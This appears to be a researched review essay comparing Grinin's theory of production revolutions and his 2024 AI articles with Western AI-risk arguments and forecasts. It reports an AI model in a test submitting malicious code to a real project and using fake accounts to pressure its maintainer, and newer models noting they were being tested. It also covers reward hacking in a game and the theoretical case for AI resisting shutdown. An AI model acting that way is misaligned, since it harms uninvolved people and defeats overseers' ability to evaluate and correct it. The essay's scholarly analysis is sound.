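Ron Nielsen of Griffith University in Australia has also objected to the revolutions themselves, arguing that long-run estimates of world output and population show no takeoff at the Industrial Revolution. He plots one divided by output, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line, and finds no bend of the kind a takeoff would produce. In his view, growth looks explosive after 1800 only because a hyperbola always steepens late.

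This fits poorly with a theory in which production revolutions raise productivity by orders of magnitude. Grinin can partly answer the objection because he dates the Industrial Revolution from 1430 to 1830, so it should not produce a sudden jump around 1760. The early output figures are also sparse and uncertain. But if one smooth curve describes all of history, the growth data give no reason to start new periods in 1430 or 1955.

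### Whether the forecast is inevitable

People were making predictions from long-run acceleration before computers existed. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe how in 1904 the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling of coal output. He later applied it to human thought, and expected progress to resemble a vertical line by 2025 at the latest. A century later, Kurzweil similarly extended a trend in microchips back to the beginning of the universe, and came to describe the singularity as humanity's destiny.

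Fisher and Severini argue that such forecasts depend less on technical knowledge than on assumptions about history, including what span of time is relevant and what shape progress takes. They distinguish people who think a technological transformation is certain from those who think it likely if present trends continue. Grinin seems closer to the second group, because he warns that his dates are hypothetical. But Komlosy reports that the 2024 book expresses no doubt that the Cybernetic Revolution will run its full course and reach every area of society.

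Komlosy is not convinced that it must. She detects "technological solutionism", the belief that technology can solve social problems, in parts of the book, and finds too little attention to the limits of supposedly self-improving systems. She also expects contradictions, unintended consequences and public resistance, and notes that forecasts from such broad statistics overlook individual people and single events. The authors discuss surveillance and authoritarian rule, and they call for regulation before the final phase arrives. But they treat politics mainly as a way to manage the revolution, while Komlosy objects that politics could change its course or stop parts of it. There is a precedent in nuclear power, which belonged to the first phase of the Cybernetic Revolution and whose growth public opposition later helped halt in several countries.

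Harper mostly summarizes the book and raises few direct objections. He notes that some scholars would extend the first agrarian phase and that people grew plants well before it. He also points out that the book's starting date of about 50,000 years ago is much later than the first fossils of *Homo sapiens*, which are 200,000 to 300,000 years old. The authors answer that social forces became more important than biology in driving human development only after that date. Harper calls the singularity an artifact of the mathematics, and the authors largely agree.

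His most important remark is that people can assess the direction of the revolution only after the fact. He adds that complex systems such as the world economy are certain to produce surprises, though nobody can predict which. This is a problem for Grinin's choice of medicine as the leading sector. Grinin identified cotton as the breakthrough industry of the Industrial Revolution about two centuries later, when he already knew which of many growing trades had changed the world, but he has to choose the Cybernetic Revolution's leading sector in advance.

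## How it compares with Western work on AI risk and AI forecasting

Grinin and many Western researchers on AI risk want governments to restrict AI early, but for different reasons. Grinin thinks the danger comes from the people who control AI. The Western researchers often share that worry, and add that a capable system could act against everyone's wishes, including its owners'. Grinin expects medicine to lead the next great change from the 2030s, while some Western forecasters expect AI to lead it before 2030.

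### What the Grinins wrote in 2024

Leonid, Anton and Igor Grinin published their two articles on the evolution of AI in March and September 2024. In the second, they discuss four popular fears: that AI will subjugate people, take their jobs, change ten times faster than before, and replace teachers within about ten years. They dismiss the first as "technological hysteria" and find some truth in the other three, but think the numbers and dates are exaggerated.

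They argue that AI cannot enslave anyone by itself, because they think it will always be a tool that people control. They see the danger in groups that could use AI to gain unchecked power, namely states, intelligence services, large corporations and people they call globalists. In their view, talk of AI enslaving humanity distracts the public from these groups. They also suspect that investors and companies stirred up much of the excitement about AI in 2023 to raise technology share prices.

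They describe some specific dangers. Political campaigns could use language models to profile how a group of voters thinks and track changes in its opinions. Chatbots could spread propaganda or act as censors. They are most alarmed by a decoder that learns to match brain scans with words while a person lies in a scanner listening to podcasts for up to 15 hours. It can then produce a rough text of what the person hears or imagines. They want this kind of research stopped. They group it with "thought cloning", a method that trains an AI agent on people's spoken reasoning, although its inventors proposed it partly as a safety measure, because a supervisor could read the agent's plans and stop a dangerous one.

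The claim about globalists is the weakest part of the argument. The Grinins name no members of this group and give no evidence of a common plan. In the first article, Grinin and colleagues present an essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari as a defense of letting algorithms make people's most important decisions. Yet in March 2023 Harari and other signers of an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful models.

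Grinin and colleagues describe alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, as strengthening good behavior and weakening bad behavior, and compare it to raising children. They accept that such training has fundamental limits, citing a 2023 paper by Yotam Wolf and colleagues, who argued that if training leaves a bad behavior any chance of occurring, some prompt can bring it out. Grinin and colleagues expect safety rules to make such failures as rare and tolerable as accidents with machines.

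They still want strict limits now, since nobody can calculate the distant consequences and it is easier to loosen a rule later than to impose one. Their proposals include restrictions on training, transparent algorithms, protection for copyrighted work and the breakup of monopolies. They also see a risk in their own proposals, because a state strong enough to restrain AI could use the same powers to censor. Their example is a planned Chinese rule against training data with more than 5 percent "illegal and harmful" content.

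The comparison with parenting does not fit the claim that AI will always be a tool, because parents raise children to become independent. The first article has a similar problem, because Grinin and colleagues list having goals, planning, and developing itself among AI's abilities and conclude that AI can really make decisions. Algorithms already make final decisions on some loans and stock trades. The Grinins hope that AI will mostly assist people, but the wider theory predicts that systems that make complex decisions without people will become dominant. Harper, in his summary of the 2024 book, expects the highest level of these systems to be "beyond human control" and finds this "both intriguing and frightening".

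Web searches in English and Russian found no later article on AI by the Grinins, but the searches did not cover the Russian journals' contents lists. Leonid Grinin's author page, *Grinin, Leonid*, lists articles from 2025 and 2026 on the state and on modernization in Africa. The page is incomplete, so he may have written more.

Korotayev, Grinin's usual co-author, has moved much closer to the Western forecasters. In *The world is on the edge of the era of technological singularity* (2025), Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev put the probability of human-level AI by 2027–2029 "close to one". A year earlier, the first Grinin article had called it "still far away". Akaev and his co-authors expect a turning point lasting 15 to 20 years, in which people and AI working together could put humanity on a better course. They give a poor reason for such confidence, which is that the dates coincide with the singularity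 in long-run evolutionary curves. Those curves contain no information about what AI systems can do.

### Why a system might not do what its makers want

The Western argument about AI risk comes partly from cybernetics itself. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded the field, warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that a machine could carry out a badly chosen purpose before anyone could step in. He concluded that people should be very sure they give the machine the purpose they want.

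The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument a more general form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a highly capable system need not care about human welfare. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that systems with very different goals have similar reasons to keep running, protect their goals from change, improve their abilities and acquire resources. A system with no hatred of people could therefore still resist being switched off, because it cannot reach its goal once it is off.

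Unintended goals can arise because developers usually train a system on something they can measure, which may differ from what they want. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a program that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, so the program learned to circle in a lagoon and repeatedly hit the same three targets. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players.

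Bostrom's argument is weaker for systems that do not pursue a goal consistently. A language model may behave very differently from one conversation to the next and may have no lasting goal to protect. The Grinins could have made this objection, but they reply instead to an emotional interview with the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Neither article discusses Bostrom or the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has made a case similar to Bostrom's.

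In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks. Grinin and colleagues give short biographies of Hinton and Bengio but leave out their warnings. Company leaders may gain from making their products sound powerful, but that is a weaker explanation for Hinton's signature, since he had just left Google to speak freely about the risks.

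### Where the two views agree

The two sides agree most about concentrated power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group could use AI to seize a state. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate, but AI could do their work and remove that check. Their argument supports the Grinins' fear and explains how it could come true, without assuming that a secret group already exists.

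They also agree that regulation should come before the danger is obvious. Grinin and colleagues quote Bill Gates on how quickly AI's limitations will disappear and conclude that governments need rules well in advance. In the same essay, Gates raised the possibility that AI could run out of control, and he later signed the extinction statement.

Some Western researchers share the Grinins' doubts about runaway AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will take decades to spread through the economy. But they oppose drastic limits on development and would rather make society better able to withstand accidents and misuse. The Grinins favor a policy closer to that of people who fear AI, even though their own view of the technology is fairly relaxed.

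### An AI that attacked a real software project

The claim that AI is only a tool is true of present systems if it means that people build them and can switch them off. It can also mean that AI does only what its users intend, but evidence from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, contradicts this.

The institute described the case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). During a cybersecurity test in July, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When its researchers replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real person with no part in the test. Yet when asked separately, the same model often said such an attack would be harmful.

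The Grinins could answer that people were still responsible. The testers had given the model internet access and turned off its safeguards against hacking. People had also set the model's task, so the case does not show that the model had a lasting goal of its own. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output also more often included statements that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

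Even so, the comparison with machine accidents does not work well. A faulty engine may injure a bystander, but it does not invent false identities to get past someone checking its work. Controlling AI's owners would not be enough to prevent such deception, because the owners may not know what their system will do. Grinin and colleagues come close to admitting this when they write that managers control a technology "at least in its primary intended use".

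### Phases, growth rates and measured performance

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, uses a method similar to Grinin's. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he divided economic history into hunting, farming and industry, each with its own steady growth rate. The economy grew over a hundred times faster in each period than in the one before. If another such jump comes, the world economy could double in weeks or even days, and Hanson later argued that machine intelligence was the most likely cause. Like Grinin, he relies on only three cases. But he bases his periods on estimates of output and population, and he counts the computer age as part of industry rather than as a separate period beginning in the 1950s.

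David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) instead fits one accelerating curve to world output since 10,000 BC and adds random shocks. He does not believe that output can become infinite, as the curve implies, and treats this result as a sign that the world economy may be unstable over the long run.

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson explains why growth might accelerate again. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output. This loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore the loop if companies could spend profits on more AI workers, which would produce more ideas.

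This is the main economic disagreement with Grinin. He expects an aging population to slow technology late in the century, whereas in Davidson's model AI can replace the missing workers and inventors. Goldman Sachs predicted that generative AI could add 7 percent to world output over ten years, and Grinin and colleagues thought even 1 percent would be optimistic. Davidson sees a serious possibility of 30 percent growth in a single year this century, roughly ten times the recent rate. Productivity figures do not show such an acceleration yet. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter.

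METR, an independent American organization that evaluates AI, measures how well models perform and does not consider long-run history. It gives models tasks and records how long skilled people need for the same work. A model's "time horizon" is the length, in human working time, of the tasks it completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about one hour in March 2025. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, combines such measurements with estimates of how much AI already speeds up research. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

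| Forecaster | Evidence | Expected change | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grinin | Phases of earlier production revolutions | Self-regulating systems, with medicine first | From the 2030s |
| Akaev and colleagues | Long-run evolutionary curves | Human-level AI | 2027–2029 |
| Hanson | Growth rates of past economies | World output doubles in weeks or days | Possibly by 2100 |
| Roodman | World output since 10,000 BC | Formula for output becomes infinite | Median of 2047 |
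| Davidson | Models of economic growth | Growth of 30 percent a year | Possibly by 2100 |
| METR | Tests of AI on mostly software tasks | Time horizon keeps doubling | Every 3.6 months |
| AI Futures Project | AI performance and research speed | AI replaces the best AI researchers | Likely 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

The two kinds of forecast have opposite weaknesses. The AI measurements cover only a few years and mostly concern software, and a trend in test results may not carry over to hospitals or factories. The AI Futures Project also changes its dates often. Grinin's theory covers thousands of years, but new evidence hardly changes his dates. If AI systems automate most AI research before 2030, his claim that the next breakthrough will come from outside information technology will be very hard to defend, even if medicine benefits greatly.

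The Grinins may have underestimated AI partly because they expected a breakthrough in computing to require a new kind of computer. Grinin and colleagues examined quantum, photonic and brain-like machines and predicted a small market for them because most people were satisfied with their existing computers. But AI advanced on conventional chips, which technology companies bought in enormous numbers. The second article also states that AI is limited because the best neural networks have dozens of layers, while the brain has hundreds of thousands or millions. The human cerebral cortex has six main layers, so the comparison gives no reason to expect a limit.

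### The 2024 predictions so far

Grinin and colleagues predicted that ChatGPT would begin to replace people in intellectual work, especially writing, within 5 to 15 years. They were right about the direction, but the change began sooner than they predicted. In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, advertisements for writing and coding jobs on a large online freelance market had fallen by 21 percent relative to those for jobs that depend on manual skills. This drop occurred in 2023, before either Grinin article came out. The study covers one freelance market, so it does not show how many salaried writers have lost work.

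They thought AI would threaten taxi and other drivers within about 30 years. It is too early to judge this forecast, which runs until around 2054. Driverless taxis have spread faster than the first article suggested when it described the field as slowing down. By spring 2025, the American company Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week. This is still a tiny share of all driving, and a fast start alone would not contradict a forecast that allows up to 30 years.

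The third prediction was about the speed of AI development. IBM had announced that the rate of change would rise tenfold. The Grinins expected a large increase but called that figure a significant exaggeration. Neither side said how to measure it. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025 and now doubles every 3.6 months, so by this measure the pace has roughly doubled. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated that the error of OpenAI's base models in predicting text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Both increases are less than tenfold, so the Grinins are still right, but the second is close enough that their confidence looks misplaced.

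The first article made another prediction that has already failed. Grinin and colleagues thought chatbots were unlikely to sell to a wide range of buyers, partly because companies were giving some services away. In *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Much of this revenue comes from businesses, but a total that large is hard to reconcile with the prediction.

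They also doubted that Stargate, a planned $100 billion computing cluster for OpenAI, would go ahead, and suspected the announcement was meant to support share prices. OpenAI relaunched Stargate in January 2025 with other partners and a target of $500 billion, and part of its first site, in Texas, was running by September. Whether the companies will spend the full amount is still unknown.

### Whether the two groups read each other

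Besides the paper by Wolf and colleagues, the second article cites Anthropic's policy on the risks of more powerful models as a first step toward safety rules. It also cites *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a collection edited by Amnon Eden and others, but only to support a general remark that AI is a major challenge. Grinin and colleagues do not respond to the book's chapters on how a superintelligent system could endanger humanity.

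Akaev and colleagues connect the two literatures more directly. They cite both Grinin's work on long-term technology growth and James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, a popular book on the danger of AI published in English in 2013. They also cite a 1993 paper on population and technology by the economist Michael Kremer, from which Roodman developed his model. The Russian and American growth models therefore have a common source, which may explain their similarity without any direct contact between the two groups.

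There is less evidence of influence in the other direction. Francis Heylighen, a Belgian researcher in cybernetics, cited Korotayev's growth models in 2007, but this citation does not use Grinin's phases. The searches found no citation of Grinin by a Western author on AI risk or AI forecasting. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the searches covered the Grinins' publications and not the reference lists of Bostrom, Hanson, Roodman, Davidson or the AI Futures Project. Alexey Turchin, a Russian who writes in English about AI catastrophes, would be a likely link between the two groups, but it is also unknown whether he cites Grinin.
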